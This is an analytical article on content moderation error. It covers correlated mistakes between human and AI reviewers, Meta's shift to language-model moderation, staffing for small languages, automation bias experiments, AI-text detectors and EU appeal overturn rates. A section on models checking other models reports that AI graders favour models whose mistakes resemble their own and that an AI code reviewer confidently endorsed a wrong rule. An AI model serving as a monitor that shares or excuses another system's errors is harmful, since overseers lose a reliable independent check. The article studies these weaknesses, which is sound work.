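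Measuring how accurately reviewers apply the exceptions to the hate speech rule, as the Board recommended, would provide better evidence. Meta (2023) replied that it had no ready sample of posts to test. Reviewers did not record why they cleared a post because doing so would leave time for fewer reviews. Meta's experts would therefore first have to assemble a sample and agree on the right answers.

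The second reviewer also had no more information than the first. Meta had tried to change this in June 2018 by letting users explain themselves in a text box during a second appeal. Reviewers, who knew that someone had already judged the post, found that only 2% of the information users gave supported a different decision. Many users just expressed anger. In December 2020 Meta also let users choose a reason from a menu, and the results suggested that extra context could affect outcomes. Meta's summary of the 2018 experiment does not give reviewers' accuracy, so it is unclear whether knowing about the earlier review helped or harmed their judgement.

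### Languages with few reviewers

Reviewers who read the language of a post can still misjudge it. The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) describes a post in which an Urdu-language newspaper in India reported a Taliban announcement that schools for girls would reopen. Meta's rules ban praise of terrorist organisations but allow news reports about them. An Urdu-speaking reviewer nevertheless removed the post as praise, and another upheld the removal on appeal.

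The Board could see why both reviewers made this mistake. Meta defined praise broadly enough to include speaking positively about a listed organisation, and did not make clear how that definition fitted with the permission to report news. These instructions probably led both reviewers to make the mistake, and being able to speak Urdu would not have solved that problem.

Language played a larger part in the third check's failure. Meta placed the removed post in its High-Impact False Positive Override queue, which is for correcting wrongful removals. It had assigned fewer than 50 Urdu speakers to the queue, although about 230 million people speak the language. Software gave the post a lower priority than others, and nobody reviewed it. The newspaper's page nominally had three human checks, but two applied the same flawed rule and the third didn't take place because there were too few staff.

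Where a platform has no reviewer for a language, it can use a translation. Errors in that translation can then mislead every reviewer who relies on it, which is another shared cause of failure. In cross-check, for example, specialists relied on a regional team's translations. Suppose a machine translation distorts 8% of innocent posts so badly that any reviewer who relies on it finds a violation, and each reviewer independently makes the same mistake on 10% of the rest. Each reviewer then errs on 17.2% of innocent posts. Two reviewers would both err on about 3% of innocent posts if their errors were independent, but they both err on 8.9% because they read the same translation.

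European law requires the largest platforms to publish information about their moderators' language expertise, at least every six months according to the European Commission. The reports due in February 2026 were the first in a common, machine-readable format, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). With a count of moderators for each language, readers can ask whether a platform could staff two separate review stages in that language.

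Two people are enough in theory but not in practice. The table assumes that each moderator is absent on 15% of working days, independently of the others, and that the software assigns appeals at random.

| Moderators who read the language | Chance that an appeal returns to the first reviewer | Working days with at least two moderators present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 72% |
| 3 | 33% | 94% |
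| 5 | 20% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 10% | Almost 100% |

A platform can set its software not to return an appeal to the first reviewer, but the appeal then has to wait whenever nobody else is at work. With two moderators, this could happen on more than a quarter of working days. Reviewing at night and on weekends takes many more people. If each moderator spends about 33 of the week's 168 hours on reviews, a platform needs five people to keep one on duty at all times, and ten to keep one on duty at each of two separate stages.

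Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok had 6,354 people moderating content in the EU in the first half of 2024, but none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. It could not have staffed even one review stage with dedicated speakers of either language. Over the same period, it reduced the number of English, French and German moderators and added staff who were not assigned to any language. Those moderators can presumably judge a violent video without understanding the words, but they would need help to judge a threat in Irish.

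TikTok's EU moderation staff had since shrunk to 3,738 by the first half of 2026, for 189 million monthly users, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). If TikTok divided these moderators among languages in proportion to users, a language would need about 500,000 users, nearly the whole population of Malta, to get ten of them. The same share of the 2024 staff would have been 17 moderators. Such cuts can leave a small language without a second stage even when they barely affect a large one.

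The threshold is about the same for Meta. Shopifreaks (2026) reported that Meta had about 5,900 EU moderators, down from about 7,700 in March, and that Instagram had 297 million EU users. If Meta assigned moderators in proportion to Instagram users, leaving out Facebook's 264 million, a language with 500,000 users would again get about ten. Neither company has to divide its staff proportionally, and a platform that wanted two stages in every EU language would have to give small languages more than their share. However, it may need fewer Maltese or Irish reviewers than a count of users would suggest, because many speakers of these languages also post in English.

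Widely spoken languages can be short of reviewers too. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares moderator numbers at YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn with estimates of how much content appears in each language. Smaller platforms left millions of EU users with no moderator for their national language. Across the platforms, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators than English for the same amount of content. Spanish has enough speakers to staff two review stages, but with far more content per moderator, a platform would find it harder to give every appeal a second review.

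### Can AI systems close the gap?

In March 2026, Meta said that its newer AI systems could handle languages used by 98% of people online, while its existing moderation supported 80 languages, Engadget reported. In a language without moderators, every case that software cannot judge gets the default outcome. Even a system with a limited understanding of the language could therefore be a real improvement.

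The figures of 80 languages and 98% of people aren't directly comparable. A few dozen languages probably account for most of what people write online, so the original 80 may already have covered a large majority of users. It is unclear how many people gain coverage, but the change could matter a great deal to those who had none.

Coverage also does not measure accuracy. In the earlier example, 2% of posts broke a rule. Suppose an AI system catches half of these violations in a language that previously had no review, but also wrongly flags 10% of innocent posts. If the platform removes everything the system flags, it will take down almost ten innocent posts for every violation it removes. In a better-served language, human reviewers could catch many of those mistakes. Meta said its new systems make fewer wrongful removals and catch more of the most severe violations, but the reported claim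 was not broken down by language.

According to documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen and cited by EFF, a digital rights organisation, Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This most likely means that 77% of the deletions were mistaken, not that the systems deleted 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts. The figure came from inside the company, covers one type of rule and predates Meta's current AI systems, so it is a poor estimate of their accuracy. But it shows that software can support a major language and still perform very badly in it. EFF adds that, five years later, researchers in the region still consider moderation there overzealous.

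For languages with less training data, mistakes can begin in the labels. EFF also describes a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit organisation, on Kiswahili and Maghrebi Arabic, which is spoken in North Africa. The report found inconsistencies, bias and inaccuracies in labelled datasets in these and similar languages, and attributed them to changes in the languages and to the small number of hired annotators who spoke them. These findings do not provide an error rate for any platform, but a system that learns from wrong labels is likely to repeat them.

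To test Meta's coverage claim, independent researchers would need a sample of posts in each language, including posts that break no rules, and reference verdicts from people who know the language and its dialects well. They could then count both kinds of error. For the harmonised European reports, platforms are asked to give the accuracy of their automated systems in each language. This is a useful start, but the platforms calculate the figures themselves, which matters most in small languages. If a platform has three moderators who read Maltese, those three may label the training data, decide appeals and supply the reference verdicts. A local expression that all three misunderstand would produce the same error at every stage, and the platform would count each verdict as correct.

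## Does a human checking an AI, or an AI checking a human, add a separate check?

People and AI systems have different weaknesses. Software doesn't get tired or skip long captions, and a person may recognise a joke that software takes literally. If they err on different posts, each can catch many of the other's mistakes. But their errors become more alike because platforms train AI systems on human verdicts, and because a reviewer who can see the AI's verdict may simply follow it.

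### Meta's claim and its employees' objections

By June 2026, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that Meta would once have sent to people. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarised a report in the Financial Times. The models learned from human reviewers' past decisions, which according to heise online included decisions on appeals.

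Meta wrote in 2025 that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", as WYSU (2025) reported. In 2026 it made the broader and more precise claim that in its tests the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. It gave these figures in June and again in November, when it attributed them to its "latest tests" in a statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Around June, Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so it is unclear which model the figures describe.

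Some employees disagree that the change has gone well. In June, one insider said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Internal critics also said Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta denied. In November, staff told The Guardian that the systems handled nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and often took down posts that should have stayed up.

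Meta and its employees could both be right, because an average can hide large differences. Suppose people are equally accurate on all posts. If the models make 25% fewer mistakes than people on nine-tenths of the posts but almost twice as many on the remaining tenth, they make 13% fewer mistakes overall. But an employee who handles complaints about that last tenth would see the system get much worse.

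Results seem to vary between rules. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, AI caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the 13% average includes this area, the improvement elsewhere must be smaller, and the models may do worse than people under some rules.

Meta has not published how many posts it tested, how often the human reviewers erred, or separate results for each language. The employees have not published any counts of mistakes. Neither side has released the number of posts that people and the models both got wrong, the figure that would matter most for a chain of reviews.

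### What a 13% improvement leaves open

Suppose a platform reviews 1,000 innocent posts and removes a post only if two reviewers agree. A human reviewer has a 60% chance of wrongly condemning each of 87 posts, perhaps because they quote hate speech to criticise it, and about a 5.2% chance of wrongly condemning each of the other 913. A single human reviewer therefore makes about 100 mistakes.

The platform now replaces the first human reviewer with an AI system that makes 87 mistakes, 13% fewer than the human made. A human still does the second review without seeing the first verdict.

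| First reviewer | Innocent posts the first reviewer condemns | Innocent posts that come down after the second review |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 100 | 34 |
| An AI that errs on the 87 posts people find hard | 87 | 52 |
| An AI that errs on 87 of the other posts | 87 | 5 |

The same improvement in average accuracy can reduce the chain's wrongful removals by 85% or increase them by half. In the second row, the AI is more accurate than the human it replaced, but it makes the mistakes that the next human is most likely to repeat. Putting the human first and the AI second would give the same totals, as long as neither sees the other's verdict.

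Training on human verdicts can produce the second row. A system that learns to predict the most common verdict will ignore a slip that one reviewer in twenty makes, but if 60% of reviewers condemn a type of innocent post, the system will learn to condemn it every time. Its average accuracy improves because it drops the random slips, but it still repeats the misreadings that most reviewers share.

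This is an extreme case. A language model also learns from much other text, and a platform can give it the wording of the rule, so it won't copy reviewers exactly. Appeal decisions may be better training data than first decisions if appeal reviewers are more accurate. But a system trained on them learns any misreading those reviewers share, and a user would rely on the same reviewers to correct it.

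Some evidence suggests that AI can find violations that people miss. Meta says that one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that none of its review teams had caught, so the AI and the people did not miss all the same scams. However, the teams may never have looked at those attempts, in which case the AI made up for a shortage of reviewers and not for their errors of judgement. Meta also doesn't say how many scams the teams caught that the AI missed, which it would need to know before removing the human check.

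Meta's testing method could also hide shared mistakes. Before deployment, the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers' decisions are treated as correct, a misreading that the system learned from them is counted as correct too.

### How a visible verdict pulls a reviewer towards it

When a reviewer sees an AI's verdict first, it suggests what to look for in the post, and a person looking for signs of hate speech can often find something that fits. Agreeing is also quicker than disagreeing, because a reviewer who disagrees has to work out why the AI is wrong. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which an AI's explanations made people rely on it too much, especially when the explanations were hard to check.

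A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI and a human each wrongly condemn 10% of innocent posts when they work alone. The human sees the AI's verdict, accepts it without further thought 30% of the time, and otherwise judges the post independently. After the AI has condemned an innocent post, the chance that the human does so too is:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%

If the AI's verdict did not influence the human reviewer, the reviewer's error rate would be 10%. When removal requires both to agree, that influence raises the number of innocent posts removed from 980 to about 3,600 out of 98,000. Testing the reviewer on posts with no visible verdict would still give an error rate of 10%, so the platform could easily conclude that its second check was as accurate as before.

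The formula has the same form as Swain and Guttmann's, and 37% falls between their moderate and high levels of dependence. As with other sources of correlation, the dependence has a partly offsetting benefit. If each reviewer misses 15% of violations when working alone, the chain misses about 480 of 2,000 violations instead of 555, because the human overrules fewer of the AI's correct decisions.

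### An experiment with reports of illegal content

Sekwenz and her colleagues tested how a visible suggestion influences people who report posts. Under the DSA, a user who reports illegal content has to explain why it is illegal, which is hard without legal training. The researchers analysed the answers of 450 people in Germany, recruited through an online platform, who saw a mock social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. Participants had to choose the provision of German criminal law that an illegal post broke, such as the ban on hate speech.

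They divided the participants into three groups of 150. The first had no AI help. The second saw one provision highlighted, with a short reason for choosing it. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance.

In the two groups with AI help, the AI was right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other. For the post it got wrong, it favoured the same incorrect provision in both groups. Even the group that saw arguments on both sides saw stronger arguments for the incorrect provision than for the other provisions.

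| Result | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

With a single suggestion, people were wrong 54% of the time after an AI error and 13% of the time otherwise. With arguments on both sides, they were wrong 26% and 18% of the time. People's errors therefore depended on the AI's errors in both groups, but much more strongly with a single suggestion. Difficulty, which makes even separate reviewers err together, is an unlikely explanation because the two illegal posts each person saw were versions of the same case, and the researchers varied the order in which the error appeared.

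The better interface did not help equally with every kind of AI error. Sekwenz and colleagues compared three:

- A near-miss was a plausible but incorrect provision, such as incitement instead of hate speech. These errors misled people most, and showing arguments on both sides helped most here.
- An overbroad suggestion was related to the post but too general. The better interface improved the choice of provision, but not the choice of penalty. Among people who saw arguments on both sides, 92% chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw a single suggestion. With only 102 people in this comparison, the difference could be due to chance.
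- An out-of-scope suggestion was legally irrelevant. People resisted these more often even with a single suggestion, so the better interface added less. Almost nobody in either group used the option to route the case as out of scope.

Nor did the arguments lead people to write better explanations of why a post was illegal.

A human reviewer is most likely to miss an AI's mistakes when they are plausible. Absurd verdicts are easier to notice, but an accurate modern system probably makes relatively few of them. As the system's obvious errors disappear, the reviewer may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

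Whether a single suggestion or arguments on both sides leads to fewer errors depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong on 10% of posts, these results imply that people will choose the wrong provision 17.4% of the time with a single suggestion and 18.8% with arguments on both sides. The single suggestion does slightly better because the AI is usually right. The two interfaces have the same error rate when the AI is wrong on about 14% of posts, although that figure relies on a small difference in accuracy when the AI was right, which was not statistically significant. At a 10% AI error rate, the AI and the person are both wrong on 5.4% of posts with a single suggestion but only 2.6% with arguments on both sides. A platform that wants the human to catch the AI's mistakes might therefore accept slightly more errors overall.

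The participants were members of the public, and professional moderators might respond differently. Experience could help moderators resist a bad suggestion, but few have the three minutes or more that participants typically took. All of the AI's mistakes were about which provision an illegal post violated, so the experiment cannot show how often people would follow an AI that wrongly judged a legal post to be illegal. Because the accuracy tests compared only the two groups with AI help, they do not establish whether people would have done better with no suggestion.

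### Do AI models make the same mistakes as each other?

A platform short of human reviewers may use one AI system to check another, but the two may make the same mistakes even if they come from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task that involved screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture tended to have similar errors, and so did large, accurate models from different developers.

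The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not apply directly to content review, because two wrong reviewers always agree when the only verdicts are "violation" and "no violation". A platform needs to know how often the second model errs on posts the first got wrong, and a test with several possible answers doesn't measure that in the same way.

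*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how similar language models are, allowing for agreement expected by chance. It found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved. When models graded other models' answers, they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. An AI that hears appeals could likewise be too lenient towards a first reviewer that reasons as it does.

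Better models make fewer mistakes, so a pair of them may be more reliable than an older pair even though their errors are more similar. But a platform that multiplied the two models' error rates to estimate how often both fail would overestimate the benefit of the second model, and the overestimate could grow with each new generation.

Adding more models does not reliably improve results. Zietsman cites a 2026 study by Pappu and colleagues in which teams of different models performed up to 37.6% worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. The models tended toward consensus instead of adopting the expert's answer. He also cites work by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen on models that vote on computer code. Popular but wrong solutions tended to win, while a method that favoured diverse solutions achieved up to 95% of the possible gain. Neither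 study concerned content moderation, but a panel of AI moderators could fail in the same way if most of its members misread a rule.

Zietsman's own small test of AI code reviewers shows how such a mistake might look to a human checker. Anthropic's Claude reviewed the program that swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft five times, and each time it gave the swapped values as the official rule and declared the program correct. A person who didn't know the rule would have had little reason to doubt this confident explanation.

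His test also shows that a second reviewer can make different mistakes from the first without catching any more errors. Amazon's Q, which is built on a Claude model, missed an error in a check of ship identification numbers all five times, although Claude caught it every time. Q found nothing that Claude had missed, so using it as a second reviewer would not have caught any additional errors in these programs.

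### Detectors of AI-generated text

Some rules require a platform to know whether a text is AI-generated, which detection software can only estimate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a study of the web from October 2026, gives unusually clear evidence on whether two detectors make the same mistakes. The researchers wanted to estimate how many web pages contain text that AI wrote or edited. Their method assumed that the detectors' errors were conditionally independent, so they tested that assumption.

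The two detectors work differently. A free version of Pangram learned to recognise AI text from labelled examples. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, which requires no labelled examples.

To measure false alarms, the researchers ran both detectors on 1.77 million English-language pages from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text, and counted every flag as a mistake. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, compared with the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was −0.002, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the detectors always err together. A platform that acted only when both detectors flagged a page would have wrongly acted on about 0.3% of these pages.

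The detectors' misses had a correlation of 0.27 on RAID, a collection of texts from many AI systems, and 0.18 on a set of essays and scientific texts that people had written with AI. On RAID, the free Pangram model missed 28% of fully AI-generated texts and Binoculars missed 27%. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same 7.6% of texts, but a correlation of 0.27 implies about 13%. Checking a text with both detectors therefore lets through about 70% more AI text than the multiplication rule predicts.

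The difference probably arises because false alarms and misses have different causes. The free Pangram model's false alarms cluster on particular websites, which suggests that something in a site's template triggers them. The model also has more false alarms than Binoculars on .com sites but fewer on government and university sites. Human-written pages that are hard for one detector are therefore not especially hard for the other, and in that case Littlewood and Miller's formula gives the same answer as the multiplication rule.

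Misses are more likely than false alarms to have a shared cause. An AI text that closely resembles human writing may lack both the patterns that Pangram has learned and the predictability that Binoculars measures. Text length does not explain the overlap, since the correlation was still 0.26 among texts of similar length. On a real platform, evasion could increase the overlap, because someone who wants to pass off AI text as their own has reason to remove every sign of it, while hardly anyone tries to set off detectors with their own writing.

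A platform therefore can't test one kind of error and assume that the result applies to the other. With these two detectors, a unanimous-removal chain would protect against wrongful removals almost exactly as well as independence implies, but a unanimous-release chain would protect against missed violations much less than its designers expected.

Visokay and colleagues also tested Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same developer as the free model. On RAID, it missed 36% of the texts that the free model had missed but only 4% of those it had caught. The correlation between the two detectors' misses was 0.43. The researchers left Pangram 4 out of their estimate because including it would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

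Even so, Pangram 4 would be the better second check. The figures imply that about 10% of the AI texts in RAID get past both it and the free model, while 13% get past both Binoculars and the free model. Pangram 4's errors overlap more with the free model's than Binoculars' do, but it makes so many fewer that the pair still lets less through. It also wrongly flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022, neither of them among the 1,593 that the free model wrongly flagged. Independence is valuable when two checks are about equally accurate, but a much more accurate second check can be worth having even when its errors are correlated with the first's.

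A human can struggle to check a detector's verdict because the text may not show who wrote it. In October 2026, days after making the award, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI. Anyone who now rereads the story has the same text the detector had and also knows its verdict. Early drafts would be a more independent source of evidence.

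### Who judges an appeal against a disabled account?

Losing an account is much more serious than having one post removed, so it matters whether an appeal gets a new judgement. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users who are wrongly banned can often appeal only through more AI, but Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

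The Oversight Board's first decision on a disabled account, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), leaves open whether a human checking an AI, or an AI checking a human, adds a separate check. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. She complained to Meta employees she knew, who escalated her complaints twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed only a post that insulted her. After the second, it identified the threats and disabled the account. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised Meta for acting so late.

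Meta itself referred the case to the Board, and the decision does not describe an appeal by the account's owner. The Board therefore had no appeal to examine in this case, and it did not find that the same system made first decisions and judged appeals.

The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, largely from users whose accounts Meta had disabled. Many wrote that the decisions seemed fully automated, even on appeal, and some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called these experiences anecdotal. People who quickly got their accounts back had little reason to comment, so the comments cannot show how common the problem is.

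An instant rejection is good evidence that nobody read the appeal carefully, but it doesn't show whether the software that rejected it was the system that disabled the account or a different one. The comments could also be compatible with Meta's statement, because some may describe appeals from before Meta published it in March 2026, or because software may reject many appeals before they reach the people who make the "final" decision.

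The Board nevertheless wrote, as a principle for all platforms, that appeals are not effective if they "run the same decision through the same automated process" with the same inputs. This is true of a system that always gives the same answer to the same input, because the appeal would repeat every mistake. A language model may vary its answers, so a second attempt could reverse some borderline bans, but it would not correct a consistent misreading.

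New information can make a second review by the same system more useful. The Board wanted users to be able to give written reasons for an appeal and platforms to prioritise human review of borderline cases. Written reasons may help only a minority of users, as Meta's 2018 experiment suggested. But someone whose account was hacked may know something decisive that no review of the posts would reveal. Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered these ideas as guidance and made no formal recommendations to Meta.

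The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced another account case in December, but that case is also unlikely to answer the question directly. A human reviewer made the first decision after two users reported the account, and the owner did not appeal. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member Michael McConnell argued that platforms should tell users whether and how AI was used in a review. If Meta did this for both the first decision and the appeal, users could at least see whether the same system had reviewed their case twice.

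## What do appeal and overturn rates say about error?

Platforms and appeal bodies often publish overturn rates, the share of cases reaching a later stage of review in which the earlier decision is reversed. The main European figures range from 30% to 74%, while Meta estimates that about one in ten of its removals is wrong. The figures can differ this much because an overturn rate covers only decisions that someone contested and a later stage could examine.

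### Reversals inside and outside the platforms

The largest figure covers appeals that platforms decide themselves. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in the DSA's first two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The Commission describes these as decisions that affected users' own content or accounts, so the figure gives little information about violations that platforms left up.

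Users can also take a dispute to an outside body. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about major platforms "in the same period" and overturned 52% of the decisions in resolved disputes. The count is surprisingly low given that one body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, made more than 10,000 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. It probably covers a shorter period or excludes some types of decision.

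Appeals Centre Europe's staff check whether a platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. According to the Centre's *Transparency Report* for that year, staff reviewed the content in 2,907 disputes and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them (59%).

In November 2026 the Centre published a higher figure. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives it as 74% and also rounds it to "three-quarters". The figure covers October 2025 to September 2026 and every type of dispute in which staff could review the content, including wrongful removals. It does not count posts that came down, because platforms can ignore the Centre's decisions. However, a Turkish report, *ACE, ilk şikayette kaldırılmayan içeriklerin yüzde 74'ünü itirazla kaldırttı*, said that 74% of posts the platforms had left up came down after an appeal.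 Anews gave the figure as "around 75%" and dated the Centre's 43,000 new disputes to April–September. The 75% may be the 74% rounded, but it is also the rate for Instagram alone, according to The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content*.

The overturn rate rose from 59% to 74% between the two reports, but their periods overlap, since both include October 2025 to March 2026. The mix of cases also changed. Staff reviewed 45 complaints about fraud left online in the earlier period and 1,098 in the later one, and they usually side with the user in such cases. If the overturn rates for fraud left up, hate speech left up and everything else had stayed the same, the new mix alone would have raised the total from 59% to about 63%. Most of the rise therefore came from higher rates within these groups. The rate for hate speech left up, for example, rose from 70% to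 82%. Platforms may have become less accurate, or users may have brought stronger cases. The Centre also more than doubled its review team, and new staff may judge differently.

### How selection changes the rate

An earlier overturn rate for appeals inside large platforms was 35%. PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* took this to mean that more than a third of moderation decisions were unjustified. That would follow only if contested decisions were as likely to be wrong as uncontested ones, but people whose posts broke no rule have more reason to appeal.

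Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 5% of them wrongly, and 20% of the users whose posts it wrongly removed appeal. Even if the appeal reviewers never make a mistake, the overturn rate depends on how many users appeal correct removals.

| Removals that are wrong | Users who appeal a correct removal | Appeals against wrongful removals | Appeals against correct removals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
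| 5% | 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 51% |
| 5% | 5% | 10,000 | 47,500 | 17% |
| 10% | 5% | 20,000 | 45,000 | 31% |

The platform in the last row makes twice as many mistakes as the one in the first row, but its overturn rate is much lower. A platform could also reduce its overturn rate by making appeals easier, if the extra appeals came mainly from people whose posts had broken the rules.

The relationship is simplest in terms of odds, the number of wrong decisions for each correct one:

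odds among appeals = odds among all removals × (appeal rate after a wrongful removal / appeal rate after a correct removal)

In the first row, there is one wrongful removal for every 19 correct ones, and users are 20 times as likely to appeal a wrongful removal. Appeals therefore involve 20 wrongful removals for every 19 correct ones, which gives the overturn rate of 51%.

The formula can also be used to estimate the error rate from the overturn rate. If platforms decided all 165 million appeals correctly, and users were equally likely to appeal correct and wrong decisions, a 30% overturn rate would mean that 30% of all the platforms' original decisions were wrong. The error rate would be 7.9% if users were five times as likely to appeal a wrong decision as a correct one, and 2.1% if they were 20 times as likely. We cannot narrow this range from the Commission's figure without knowing how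 often users appeal each kind of decision.

Appeal reviewers also make mistakes, often the same ones as the first reviewers. Suppose that, in the first row, they uphold 40% of the wrongful removals and restore 5% of the posts that broke a rule. The overturn rate then falls from 51% to 33%. A platform could mistake this fall for an improvement in its first reviewers' accuracy. A low overturn rate can therefore mean that the first decisions were accurate or that the appeal stage repeated their errors.

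Mistakes that survive the platform's appeal can then produce a high overturn rate at an outside body. In the example, the platform leaves 4,000 wrongful removals and 9,025 correct ones in place after appeal. If 10% of the wronged users and 2% of the others go to an outside body that never errs, it overturns about 69% of the decisions it reviews, compared with 33% for the platform, although only 5% of the original removals were wrong. Together, the two appeals correct 6,400 of the 50,000 wrongful removals, or about 13%.

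These invented figures resemble the European ones, but the real appeals do not form a single sequence. The Commission's 165 million decisions restricted content or accounts, whereas about three-quarters of the cases whose content the Centre reviewed in the year to March 2026 concerned posts that platforms had left up. Multiplying the 30% by the 59% would therefore not give a valid error rate.

### Which disputes go further?

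*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes an experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec that influenced the DSA. In a laboratory game that imitated content moderation, access to an outside dispute body made the platform's decisions more accurate. But the body's decisions bound the platform, and users paid a significant fee that was refunded only if they won. Such a fee would discourage some people with weak cases.

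The DSA lets certified bodies charge users a small fee, but all eleven are now free. Sullivan and colleagues think competition explains this, because users can choose between bodies and a free one is more attractive. Having no fee should bring in more weak cases and lower the overturn rate, even if platforms were no more accurate. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator abolished the fee in March 2026, so comparing its overturn rates before and after could provide a rough test.

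In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), the legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein proposed the best-known theory of which disputes go to court. They argued that people settle cases with a predictable outcome, so the cases that reach court tend to be close. Under certain assumptions, plaintiffs then win about half the time, whatever the law is.

The same argument can apply to a moderation rule. Suppose a platform removes posts that score above 50 on a 100-point severity scale, and both the user and the platform can estimate a post's score to within about five points. If a post scores 20 or 80, both can predict the outcome, and one of them gives way. The disputed posts score between about 45 and 55, and users win roughly half of those cases. If the platform raises its limit to 70, it leaves up many more posts, but the disputed ones now score between about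 65 and 75 and users still win about half, so the overturn rate barely changes.

Priest and Klein's theory fits European appeals only loosely, because it assumes that both sides bear costs and have similar stakes. Under the DSA, users pay nothing, so they have little reason to drop a weak case. Platforms pay whether they win or lose, which gives them a reason to concede early. Pingen's 52% is close to the one half that the theory predicts, but the Centre's later figure is 74%.

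Early reversals by platforms can still distort the overturn rate. Appeals Centre Europe now lets users give a platform a chance to reverse its decision when the Centre first contacts it. If platforms use this to correct their obvious mistakes, the Centre will be left with harder cases and may overturn a smaller share of them. The overturn rate could then fall because the process had improved, but it might not fall if the Centre counted the early reversals as overturned decisions.

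Organisations that look for violations can raise the overturn rate. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 1,000 posts that three civil society groups had reported and platforms had left up. The groups were digiQ in Slovakia, the NEVER AGAIN Association in Poland and the Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium. The Centre sided with the groups in 68% of cases, and with digiQ in 84%. The groups' cases made up almost half of the left-up posts that the Centre reviewed. Without them, its overturn rate for such posts would have been about 58% instead of 63%, so the groups' expertise explains only a small part of the high rate.

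Another group, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of racist comments about a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. The Centre had reviewed 20 of them by the time of its report and overturned Meta's decision every time. Many of the submitted comments compared Black players to monkeys, so the 20 decisions may reflect one mistake that Meta repeated. A few similar posts from another match could change the overturn rate again.

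The Oversight Board chooses its own cases, so its reversal rate is even harder to interpret. It looks for cases that raise important questions about Meta's policies, which are likely to include an unusually large share of disputed decisions. If the Board took only cases in which it expected to disagree with Meta, it would overturn almost every decision, however accurate Meta was overall. Meta also sometimes reverses itself before the Board decides, as it did with the post about Öcalan's imprisonment. The reversal rate measures the quality of Meta's original decisions only if it includes these cases. Otherwise, it measures how often Meta and the Board still disagree after a careful second review.

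### Errors in closed cases

In the appeal example, 40,000 of the 50,000 users whose posts the platform wrongly removed never appealed. Their cases never reached a later review stage, so these mistakes do not appear in any overturn rate, and would not even if every appeal reviewer were perfect.

Missed violations are even less likely to reach an appeal. Someone has to see the post, recognise that it breaks a rule, report it, and then contest the platform's refusal to act. A woman in a fabricated intimate video may not know it exists. People who share a scam or a racist joke in a closed group have little reason to report it, and scam victims may notice only after the post has gone.

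According to Appeals Centre Europe, the vast majority of the digiQ cases contained Slovak hate speech that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. When an organisation starts to collect such posts, the number of recorded errors rises even if the platforms' accuracy stays the same. A language without a similar organisation may have just as many missed violations but produce almost no disputes. The number of disputes is therefore a poor guide to where moderation is worst, especially in languages with few speakers.

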